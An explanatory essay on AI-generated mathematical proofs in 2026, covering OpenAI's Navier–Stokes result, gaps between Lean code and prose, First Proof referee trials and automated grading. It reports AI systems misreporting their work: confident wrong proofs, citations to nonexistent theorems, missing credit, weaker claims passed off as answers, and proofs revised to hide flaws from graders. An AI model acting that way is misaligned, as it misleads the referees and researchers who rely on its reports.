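On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the effort began on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. They ran many copies of an internal model, more capable than the company's flagship GPT-6 Astra, as agents that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. Some groups of agents received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

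The agents first succeeded on an easier problem. Nearly 100 of them, working for about 50 hours, found a blow-up for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems, showed them the Euler result, and passed the best ideas from each group to the rest. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work used roughly 130 billion tokens, or units of generated text. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts the cost at $6 million to $10 million, at the prices OpenAI charges for its best public model.

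The solution starts with a fluid at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inward and stretches until it is long and thin "like spaghetti". *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) gives the rates. If the blow-up happens at time 1, the vortex's width at time *t* shrinks like (1 − *t*)^(1/2) and its length like (1 − *t*)^(1/2 − *h*), where *h* is a positive number below 1/100. The speed grows no faster than (1 − *t*)^(−1/2 − *h*). Multiplying the volume by the square of the speed gives an energy of at most about (1 − *t*)^(1/2 − 3*h*), which goes to zero, so the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

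The force *f* is defined after the flow is chosen. Any smooth flow of an incompressible fluid solves the equations if you set *f* equal to the left-hand side. The difficulty is keeping *f* smooth right up to the moment of blow-up, when several terms on the left become infinite. Those terms have to cancel almost perfectly, and most of the work went into finding a flow for which they do.

OpenAI published a 166-page manuscript with the Lean code. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans", but that mathematicians generally accept the result because the code compiles. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof from an AI model to date, provided it survived further scrutiny. The code covers both infinite and periodic space, according to *Formalization of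 the Galerkin Construction for the Two-Dimensional Navier–Stokes Equations in Lean* (2026). OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

### Whether C was the right question

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (2026), Howlett of Scientific American describes C as a loophole that the language model found and exploited. Most specialists had been trying to make the equations blow up without an external force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago accepted that OpenAI had settled the Clay problem, but told Howlett that "the most important problem is unsolved".

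There was a loophole, but the model didn't find it. C had been in the official problem for 26 years, and OpenAI says its researchers gave C and D to some of the groups themselves. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent the past few years building external forces that cause blow-ups, and OpenAI's proof uses a similar method, according to Howlett in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (2026). Córdoba doesn't accept that the forced problem is artificial, since every known fluid is subject to some external force.

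Gravity is not much like the force in OpenAI's proof, however. Constantin and colleagues show that this force can't be *real analytic* near the point of blow-up. Zero is analytic, so the force can't simply be removed there either. The values of a real analytic function in any small region determine it everywhere. If the force were analytic, the flow would also be analytic at every moment before the blow-up. The centre of OpenAI's vortex is perfectly symmetrical about an axis, so the whole flow would then have to be symmetrical too. But they show that a symmetrical flow with OpenAI's growth rates can't blow up.

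Howlett reports this as proof that OpenAI's method can never solve the unforced problem, barring some completely new idea. The theorem is narrower, covering only flows with a symmetrical core and those particular growth rates, and a different construction might have neither. Constantin and colleagues also say they have not verified OpenAI's proof and assume its stated properties.

*Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) partly answers the complaint that the force is contrived. It shows that, for a fluid starting at rest, forces that cause a blow-up exist arbitrarily close to every smooth force that doesn't. The proof brings the fluid to rest in a tiny region and inserts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blow-up there. But the measure of closeness largely ignores fine detail, and the inserted force is as contrived as the original, only smaller. Such forces can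 also still be rare, just as a real number picked at random is almost certainly not a fraction even though every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, now claim the stronger result. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they had published a proof that the Euler equations can blow up with a smooth external force, which Tao (2026) called "a remarkable achievement". On 20 November, hours after Alpöge posted the Riemann proof, the two released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no external force. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that they published it before they had finished editing because they feared others would publish first, and that it still needs thorough checking. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), also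 from November, still describes the unforced problem as open. OpenAI's theorem will remain true if the new proof is correct, but the new proof will be the one that answers the question Silvestre had in mind.

### Whether the Lean proof follows the paper

On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that OpenAI's manuscript and Lean code contain different arguments (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*). The Lean check therefore can't certify the manuscript.

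The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is −1 or more. In one test, GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof of this, based on the factorization (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that the Lean file compiled might conclude that the original proof was fine.

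An automatic translation system usually writes some Lean code, checks whether Lean accepts it as a proof of the theorem, and revises it until Lean does. Nothing in this loop rewards staying close to the prose, and if the prose contains an error, the system can only succeed by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues work through two differences between the manuscript and the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof. Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript takes a function *F* and constructs a second function whose rate of change in a fixed direction is *F*. To control the first *m* derivatives of the second function, the manuscript needs *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, whereas the Lean code needs *m* + 5. The manuscript breaks *F* into waves and adds terms that shrink like 1/|*k*|³ as the frequency *k* grows, while the terms in the Lean proof shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴. Both sums are finite in two dimensions,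 so this difference gives no reason to think that the manuscript's lemma is false, but the kernel checked the weaker version, which requires the extra derivative.

The other difference is in the proof that two solutions with the same force and starting flow must be identical. Statement C needs this because one solution that blows up doesn't rule out another that stays smooth. The manuscript and the code reach different bounds here. The manuscript cites a general theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses an easier special case and some extra steps.

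The team also asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies in these two places, and it found each in about three minutes. But the researchers had told it in the prompts that they were already worried about the translation, so its agreement is weak evidence by itself. The line-by-line comparison of the code with the manuscript is much stronger evidence.

Such departures may be routine. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system built to translate research mathematics into Lean often replaces a construction with one that is easier to handle. For example, where a proof picks the larger of two non-negative numbers *A* and *B*, the system might use *A* + *B* + 1, which is bigger than both and avoids a case distinction. Human formalizers simplify too, as Commelin's team did with Scholze's proof, but they can usually say where.

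*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and his team does not claim that the manuscript is wrong. The theorem is therefore not in dispute, but the 166 pages of prose, the only version that people can try to learn from, may still contain mistakes.

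Bastounis and colleagues go a little too far when they write that a formal proof gives no information about whether the prose proof is correct. The Lean check rules out one way the prose proof could be wrong, which is that the theorem is false, but the prose could still be a bad proof of a true theorem. Anyone counting AI successes should credit OpenAI's system with one formal proof, and not count the prose proof as a success or a failure until somebody has refereed it.

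CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* says that some Lean proofs from OpenAI turned out not to match their claims or to rest on non-standard assumptions. It doesn't identify the proofs, so it is hard to know how serious the faults were.

### How to test for a mismatch

The obvious test is to have an expert read the formal statement. This works best when the statement is older than the proof, as with Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, because several people will have had time to find mistakes and nobody will have shaped the wording to suit a proof. The expert also has to read the definitions, because "smooth" means whatever the file defines it to mean, and that definition may depend on a dozen others. This reading is slow, and the collection of mathematics that OpenAI released in October includes 121 problems in theoretical computer science alone, according to Chen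 and colleagues.

If a trusted formal version of the claim already exists, software can compare a new version with it. *BEq+* tries several Lean tactics to prove each statement from the other. Suppose the trusted version is "for every number there is a larger one" and the new version is "there is a number larger than every number". The new version is false, so anything can be proved from it, including the trusted version. But the new version can't be proved from the trusted one, so BEq+ rejects it.

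BEq+ can also reject a good translation. Chen and colleagues point out that when it finds no proof, the search may have been too limited. Using a much stronger prover would create the opposite problem, because any two theorems are logically equivalent, and a prover that can prove both from scratch doesn't need to derive one from the other. With a strong enough prover, BEq+ would accept "1 + 1 = 2" as a faithful translation of Fermat's Last Theorem. The test is informative only if the tactics are too weak to prove the theorem by themselves, and they may be strong enough to prove easy theorems.

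*Shadow-Bench* breaks the comparison into parts, using a set of auxiliary statements, or *shadows*, that together capture the original claim. For example, the claim that an equation has exactly one solution could have two shadows, "at least one solution" and "at most one solution". The translation must imply each shadow, and the shadows together must imply the translation. A translation that says only that a solution exists fails on "at most one solution", which shows what is missing. The second requirement catches translations that claim too much. Both requirements depend on finding proofs, so a failed search can again reject a good translation. If the shadows leave out part of the claim, a translation with the same omission will pass.

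A theorem new to research usually has neither a reference version nor shadows. For such cases, Chen and colleagues describe a method in which two language models compare the Lean statement with the original text, and both must approve it. Human reviewers have validated this criterion, but two models can still misread a sentence in the same way. Agreement between two models is a weaker safeguard than agreement between two kernels, because the models judge meaning without fixed rules.

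Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. If so, no method can be perfect. But this result is about the worst case, and it can't be used to predict how often a good translator will go wrong on ordinary papers.

Chen and colleagues measured how often their own system's formal statements matched the original claims. One agent writes the Lean statement of the main theorem and reviews its meaning before other agents start on the proof. The statement is then fixed, so the other agents can't weaken the claim to make a proof succeed. On 143 problems in theoretical computer science, nearly all of the system's statements compiled, but only about 57% to 62% were faithful to the original. About 55 to 60 problems therefore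 lacked a faithful statement, even though the code for most of them compiled.

The kernel will stop some of these mistranslations, because a true claim that becomes false in translation can't be proved. It won't stop mistranslations that make the claim easier to prove. A prover is more likely to succeed on an easier claim, so statements that are too easy could be more common among the completed proofs than among the translations.

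## What referees and automated graders find in proofs written in prose

Lean certified OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem, but nobody has certified the 166 pages of prose published with it. Many AI-produced proofs have no Lean version, so the only way to find out whether they are right is to read them. The reader can be a specialist or, because specialists are scarce, another language model.

The best evidence of what specialists find comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved themselves but not yet published. It ran rounds in February, June and October 2026.

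### The February trial

On 5 February, 11 mathematicians posted ten *lemmas*, minor theorems that lead up to a larger result, from their own unpublished work. They also posted encrypted solutions and gave everyone a week to try the problems. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that when the organisers tried language models themselves, the models produced confident proofs for every problem, but correct ones for only two. Counting one proof per problem, the solve rate and the claim precision were both 20%.

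Keeping the answers secret was difficult. The models solved two of the problems, but there was already a proof of something nearly identical to one of them, the ninth. An archived copy of the Fields medallist Martin Hairer's website contained a sketch of the solution to the first problem, although the models still couldn't fill in the gaps.

OpenAI and Google did better. OpenAI at first thought six of its ten proofs were probably correct. Six days later, *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lowered the figure to at least five, because OpenAI now believed its proof of problem 2 was wrong. According to Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026), Google DeepMind's system Aletheia seemed to solve six, though experts disagreed about one. Together the two companies solved as many as eight problems, at least partially. Daniel Litt told Howlett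 that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

These scores depend partly on the people running the models. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that looked promising, asked the model to expand proofs after experts commented, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts by hand. Nobody formally graded the entries, and the organisers found some of them nearly impossible to vet, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department.

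### Ten problems, four systems and thirty referees

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited referees. *Nature* called this round the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and gives a verdict on every proof.

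Each contributor supplied a problem with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages, and promised not to discuss it with an AI system except through a service that kept no data. In late April the contributors used such a service to test their problems on several leading models, with a 30-minute limit. They dropped two problems, one because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and the other because a model searched and found a paper that quickly led to the answer. The models solved none of the remaining ten. Because of this screening, a solve rate on this set may understate how well a model would do on unscreened lemmas.

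Four systems took part. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and check and combine its answers. ETH Zurich and Aarhus University entered ProofCouncil, and UCLA entered its Moonshot Harness, both built mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

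In early June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the proofs. The proofs carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger, so the referees didn't know which system had written each one. Two or three referees read each proof and chose one of four ratings, and the editors then settled on a single verdict. The top two ratings counted as passes.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Passed |
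|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 17 of 39 |

ProofCouncil has nine proofs because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering problem 6. The Momus team also reported technical faults that corrupted its run, so Momus's score may be too low.

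The headline result was that AI had solved seven of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research mathematics, points out that this is the combined total for all four systems, not a 70% score for any one of them. Nine of the survey's authors worked on the UCLA entry, so they had no obvious reason to play the number down. Of the 39 proofs, 17 (44%) passed.

Calculating claim precision means leaving out the failed submissions that stated they were incomplete. ProofCouncil stated clearly that it had not proved problem 4. Of the eight proofs it did present, six passed, so its claim precision was 75%. The editors' summaries don't mention any such statement from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so its claim precision was about 50%, the same as its solve rate. OpenAI's prompt may partly explain the lack of such statements, since it told the model not to return until it had a complete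 proof.

A pass from these referees is also weaker than acceptance by a kernel. A proof with a mathematical gap could still get "minor revisions" if the referee was sure that a specialist could fill the gap and that nobody would need to check the repair. A kernel would reject the proof until someone filled the gap. But the referees had to decide whether each proof answered the question, which no kernel can do.

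Even that could be a matter of judgement. In Problem 3, each coin lands heads with probability *p*. The coins have weights that add up to 1, and you score the total weight of the coins that land heads. The task is to find every *p* for which the chance of scoring at least *p* is at least *p*, whatever the weights. The claim fails for *p* = 0.6, because with two coins of equal weight you need two heads, and the chance of that is only 0.36. ProofCouncil proved the claim for fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 and for one further family, and disproved it for every other value above 1/3 except 1. This left many smaller values open, but the contributors' own solution was also partial, and the referees passed ProofCouncil's answer.

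### What the referees found wrong

The failed proofs often went wrong where they relied on other people's work. Problem 5 is about whether a system that changes randomly over time can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem about what happens from almost every starting point, but used it as though it covered every starting point. The theorem allows exceptions that have probability zero under the known equilibrium, and a second equilibrium could lie among them. The submission called this step the "key point". A non-specialist would have had trouble finding the mistake, because the theorem is real and the version ChatGPT used differs from it only by the word "almost".

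The same model's proof of problem 4 had a more blatant flaw. It relied on a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by the geometer Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, so the rest of the argument was easy. All three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

For the coin problem, UCLA's harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro each relied on two lemmas that were not in the published papers they cited. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA lemmas. A slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would have settled a form of a conjecture that is still open. On problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and attributed the definition to a paper older than the concept.

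Some errors were easier to catch. Momus based its attempt at problem 4 on two inequalities between quantities that grow at different rates. If you double every length, one side becomes 16 times as large and the other 32 times, so neither inequality can hold at every size. On two other problems, Momus tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer.

The referees also complained repeatedly that the systems explained the easy parts at length and rushed the hard ones. UCLA's solution to problem 9 justified a step with the fact that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. ChatGPT's proof of problem 8 was pleasant to read until the crucial step, where it gave a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cited several important but irrelevant books and papers.

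Howlett reports that in the first round, models also made crucial errors deep inside tedious calculations. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Howlett that these were often mistakes that no human who knew the vocabulary would make. A referee who skims routine calculations to save time, as many do with a competent colleague's paper, could easily miss them.

Even correct proofs could mislead readers about their sources. All three passing solutions to problem 2 closely followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them reused his labels for points and lines without citing the paper. The editors say that a journal would probably have rejected one of these immediately if a human had submitted it. They passed because the referees had instructions not to fail a correct proof over its citations. The missing citations count against the systems on honest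 reporting, but they are little evidence of whether the systems get the mathematics right.

### How often the referees agreed

Abouzaid and colleagues publish each referee's recommendation but no overall rate of agreement. The disagreements the editors describe are between neighbouring ratings. One referee thought ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 was essentially flawless, and another wanted minor revisions. For problem 8, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's proof needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The proof rested on a "fact" that isn't in the literature. The referees spent a lot of time trying to prove it and concluded that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. Neither disagreement affected whether the proof passed, and the editors' summaries include none that did.

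Referees elsewhere would probably agree less than those at Harvard, who read proofs of at most 12 pages, had a human solution for comparison, and could ask each other mathematical questions. A journal referee with a long AI-written proof of an open problem usually has none of these advantages. In the February round, which had no formal grading, experts still disagreed about one of Aletheia's proofs weeks later.

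### Penalizing wrong proofs

*From Solvers to Research* explains that the organisers changed the scoring for the October round so that a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank page or an openly partial result scored zero for correctness. Suppose a right proof earned one point and a wrong one lost one. A system would then gain on average from submitting a proof only if the proof was more likely to be right than wrong, so it would need to estimate its chances. The penalty also reflects the time a referee loses on a bad proof.

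Five systems tried ten new problems, whose known solutions ran to at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running alone, solved seven. A harness built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, and all of its submissions contained major errors. The results chart in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) shows that Anthropic's entry, Siege, did not submit solutions to some problems.

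The organisers say that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. ProofCouncil's two extra problems seem to include problem 6, which it never answered, though according to the June report it would plausibly have produced a flawless proof. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds, because the problems and the scoring both changed. Ten problems is also a small sample. GPT-6 Astra is probably better at such problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but solving seven instead of five would be weak evidence of that by itself.

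### Using a language model as the referee

An automated grader is a language model instructed to judge a proof. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), for example, the prompt contains the problem, a correct solution, grading guidelines and the proof to grade, and the model explains its reasoning before awarding points. This method suits competition problems, which come with an official solution, but an open problem has no known solution to compare a new proof with. A grader that is good at spotting departures from a known argument may be much worse at following an unfamiliar one.

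Systems that search for proofs already use graders to decide when to stop. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and used its own panel to choose which proofs to submit. All six submitted proofs passed the panel. The official graders gave four of them full marks and gave each of the other two one point out of seven. If passing meant that a proof was judged correct, two of the six passes were false acceptances.

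*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system called Ansatz. Several agents work on a problem, and whenever one of them produces a candidate proof, a separate model reviews it. If the reviewer accepts the proof, the system stores the claim with a list of the earlier claims it depends on. If a claim later turns out to be faulty, the system removes it and everything that depends on it.

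Keeping track of dependencies matters because small risks add up over a long proof. If a proof uses 20 accepted lemmas and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 18% chance that at least one is wrong, and the theorem could then fail even if the final step is correct.

On the ten problems from First Proof's June round, Ansatz's model reviewer accepted complete proofs of nine, and Jiang and colleagues counted a partial result on the tenth as a pass. The human referees had passed only five of the ten proofs from UCLA's earlier harness. Some of the difference may be real progress, since Ansatz is a newer system and continued its searches on some problems. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's approval differs from expert validation. A specialist's opinion would be especially useful for the proof of Guth's geometry problem, one of the nine, because none of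 the systems made substantial progress on it in June.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the June referee reports into a test for graders, called FirstProofGradingBench. It discards all the proofs from one error-ridden system, presumably Momus, and keeps 16 of the 39 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The graders could search the web, so the researchers blocked GitHub and the First Proof site, where the referee reports are, and checked which sites the graders visited.

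Before the main check, the procedure adds a step in which a model compares the theorem proved with the original problem. This is sensible because UCLA's submission for problem 4 proved a weaker theorem than the one posed, and a grader that looked only for faulty steps might have passed it.

Sixteen proofs are too few to show that a grader is safe to rely on. A grader that rejected every proof would be right on the 13 flawed ones, or 81% of the total. A grader that caught all 13 could still accept as many as 21% of flawed proofs in general, at 95% confidence. With only three correct proofs, one mistaken rejection changes the measured false rejection rate by 33 percentage points.

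Using several graders doesn't help if the system records their answers incorrectly. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a proof attempt that was wrongly presented as a solution. The system sent it to three models for review. Gemini found fatal flaws and GPT also rejected it, but Claude returned no review because the request failed. The software recorded the failure as a rejection, so the stored result looked like a unanimous verdict from three reviewers.

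Treating a failed request as a rejection is cautious because it can't cause a wrong proof to be accepted. But it can reject a correct proof, and it makes the graders seem to agree more than they do. The programs that checked the Riemann proof avoided this by reporting "declined" separately from "rejected".

### How many accepted proofs are wrong

Suppose a system produces 700 candidate proofs, and an automated grader passes 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. The number of wrong proofs it passes depends on how many of the 700 were correct, as the table shows for two cases.

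| | 30% of candidates are right | 5% of candidates are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right proofs | 210 | 35 |
| Wrong proofs | 490 | 665 |
| Right proofs accepted | 189 | 31.5 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 24.5 | 33.25 |
| All accepted proofs | about 214 | about 65 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are wrong | 11% | 51% |

The grader is equally good in both columns. The second column has more wrong proofs for it to miss and fewer right ones for it to accept, so a proof it passes is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. This matters most on hard open problems, where most attempts fail.

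In the second case, keeping wrong proofs below 1% of those passed would require the grader to pass no more than about one wrong proof in 2,000. To demonstrate a rate that low, the grader would have to reject every proof in a test set of roughly 6,000 wrong proofs, and FirstProofGradingBench has 13.

A kernel without a soundness bug accepts no invalid proofs in either column. It may also accept fewer correct proofs, because somebody has to formalize them first. If half of the correct proofs could be formalized, the kernel would accept 105 in the first column and 17 or 18 in the second. Some of those could still prove the wrong statement. The calculation in the table then applies to these mismatches, which will also be a larger share of the accepted proofs when few of the original claims have been proved.

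A search system can also make a fairly good grader look much worse by trying again after each rejection. Suppose the system can't solve a problem, but each wrong proof it submits has an independent 5% chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and a grader that catches one bad argument may catch similar ones. But if the system uses the grader's comments to revise its proof, it may learn to hide the flaw instead of fixing it.

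### Whether refereeing can keep up

Producing a proof is now much cheaper than refereeing it. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all ten problems cost $36. First Proof needed 30 experts for two days to grade that round's proofs, which numbered at most 50. In June, 30 experts met for two days to grade 39 proofs, which is about a day and a half of expert time per proof.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's 6 October release of mathematics papers covered 372 open problems, 42% of which came with a complete Lean certificate. That leaves about 216 without one. Refereeing one proof for each of these at First Proof's June pace would take about 330 days of expert time, or 11 days if split among the 30 Harvard referees.

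So experts may be able to keep up with the results that companies choose to release. The estimate is optimistic, though. It took several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each First Proof problem, even though the problems had short proofs and a human solution was available for each. Even results with Lean certificates need a mathematician to read the formal statements, and nobody had confirmed those statements when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

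Some results are also far longer than anything First Proof has graded. In late October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it, so no other specialist can help to check it yet.

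By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs from its 6 October release and withdrawn three, according to Leech and colleagues. These repairs and retractions cover only the mistakes that somebody found, so they don't give an error rate. A single correction shows only that the system can make that mistake. Referees read all 39 of First Proof's June proofs, so First Proof can report that 22 of them failed.

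Those 39 proofs came from a controlled test. An open competition better indicates what might arrive if anyone could submit an AI-written proof. The Ramanujan Challenge received 228 submissions, according to *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026). Its organisers used AI-assisted evaluation, but people also graded the prose and any accompanying code separately. Of the submissions that answered the main questions, 88% included Lean code or computer algebra calculations, which the graders could run.

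The best argument for automated grading is that it can reduce the number of proofs a human referee has to read. Going by the second column of the table, a referee could read the 65 proofs that the grader accepted instead of all 700, and would miss only three or four of the correct ones. Half of the 65 are wrong, but that matters little here because the referee will read them anyway. A grader's objections are also easier to verify than its approval. If the objection is that a cited paper doesn't contain the theorem attributed to it, someone can open the paper and look, whereas confirming that a proof has no errors means checking the whole proof.

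The case against automated grading is strongest when the grader makes the final decision. The model that wrote a proof and the model that grades it may have been trained on much of the same text, so the grader may accept the same bad arguments as the writer, and a second grader may accept them too. The errors that the First Proof referees found were often in the use of other papers, so a grader that doesn't read those papers carefully will miss them.

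Screening also creates work if it encourages people to submit more proofs. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science predicted to The Indian Express (*As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*) that "the journal economy will collapse" if a model as good as a Fields medallist becomes available for $100 a month. Journals do rely largely on unpaid referees, whereas First Proof pays its referees in research funding.

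Specialists will probably read the proofs of the most famous results. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it a "spectacular solution" (Johnson, 2026, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*). Specialists are less likely to read the proof of a minor lemma in a batch of several hundred papers, even though another mathematician may want to build on it. For such results, a proof that only an automated grader has accepted should count as a candidate. Anyone using the grader's verdicts to calculate a model's solve rate should first have experts check a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected proofs.

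## Error rates on fixed sets of problems

Companies rarely publish their failures, so an announcement of 13 solved problems would look the same whether the company had tried 15 or 700. Chen and colleagues report that 22 of the 121 theoretical computer science problems in OpenAI's October release had no complete Lean proof. The other 99 are 82% of the total, but this is not a solve rate because OpenAI chose which problems to release.

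With a fixed set, the tester chooses the problems in advance, runs the system on all of them and counts every failure, so the solve rate has a known denominator. If the tester also separates wrong proofs from missing ones, they can calculate claim precision, the share of claimed proofs that are correct. Both figures depend on which problems the tester chose and how many attempts the system had at each.

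### One success in many attempts

Researchers often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds on 2% of its attempts has a pass@200 of 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. On average, four of its 200 proofs are correct. That may be good enough with Lean, since the kernel rejects the other 196. Someone who has no checker and picks a proof at random has only a 2% chance of getting a correct one.

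The table compares pass@k with a stricter measure, the probability that every attempt succeeds, which is *p*^*k*.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one of 10 | At least one of 200 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 98% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 90% |

The success rate in any row is enough for a mathematician who wants one proof of a conjecture and has enough computing time and a kernel to check the attempts. For someone who gives the system ten jobs and can't check the results, the relevant figures are in the last column, where even a system that succeeds on 90% of attempts does poorly.

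The formula fails if the attempts aren't independent. Suppose one system has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems, while another always solves the same two and never solves the rest. Both succeed on 2% of attempts. But with 200 tries per problem, the first would solve about 98 problems and the second would still solve two. So testers have to measure pass@k by running each problem many times. If 3 of 10 attempts at a problem succeed, there are 252 ways to pick five of the ten, and 21 contain only failures. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

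A system can also use its attempts to revise one proof instead of starting again. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, report both pass@k and refine@k, which counts success after repeated revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall on their two sets of Lean problems. Newer benchmarks usually treat revisions as part of a single attempt, so a score that looks like pass@1 may include dozens of rejected drafts.

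### FormalProofBench

In *FormalProofBench*, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems from advanced textbooks and qualifying exams, including 56 in real analysis and 34 in probability. Six people with Lean experience wrote the formal statements, and at least one other person reviewed each one.

Each model received the problem in English and in Lean. It then had 40 turns, with up to six tool calls per turn, to search Mathlib, run Lean code and submit a proof. A problem counted as solved only if Lean accepted the submitted proof.

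These are some of the results from March 2026. The last column divides the cost per problem by the solve rate.

| Model | Solve rate | Cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Thinking) | 33.5% | $1.34 | $4.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.5% | $1.26 | $6.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 18.0% | $0.84 | $4.67 |
| GPT 5 | 17.0% | $0.89 | $5.24 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 12.5% | $0.05 | $0.40 |
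| GPT 5 Mini | 7.0% | $0.21 | $3.00 |

The best model solved 67 of the 200 problems and took an average of 67 minutes on each. GPT 5 Nano beat the larger GPT 5 Mini, which suggests that the scores depend on more than mathematical ability.

Weak runs often turned into repeated searches for lemmas that don't exist, while stronger models tended to start running code early. But running code was only modestly linked to scoring well. GPT 5 did comparatively well while running code very few times, and Grok 4.1 Fast ran a lot of code but solved only 4% of the problems.

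Ravi and colleagues also compare individual proofs. On an exercise in algebraic geometry, Claude Opus 4.5 found the right strategy, but Lean couldn't infer some of the facts that the proof left implicit. GPT 5.2, which solved only 13.5% of the set, stated those facts explicitly and succeeded. On a problem about measures, Gemini 3 Pro followed much the same plan as Claude's successful proof but failed because it applied lemmas about real numbers to non-negative reals, which Lean treats as a different type. A human referee might have asked only for minor revisions to the two failed proofs. A low score on a formal benchmark therefore reflects both mathematical mistakes and trouble writing Lean.

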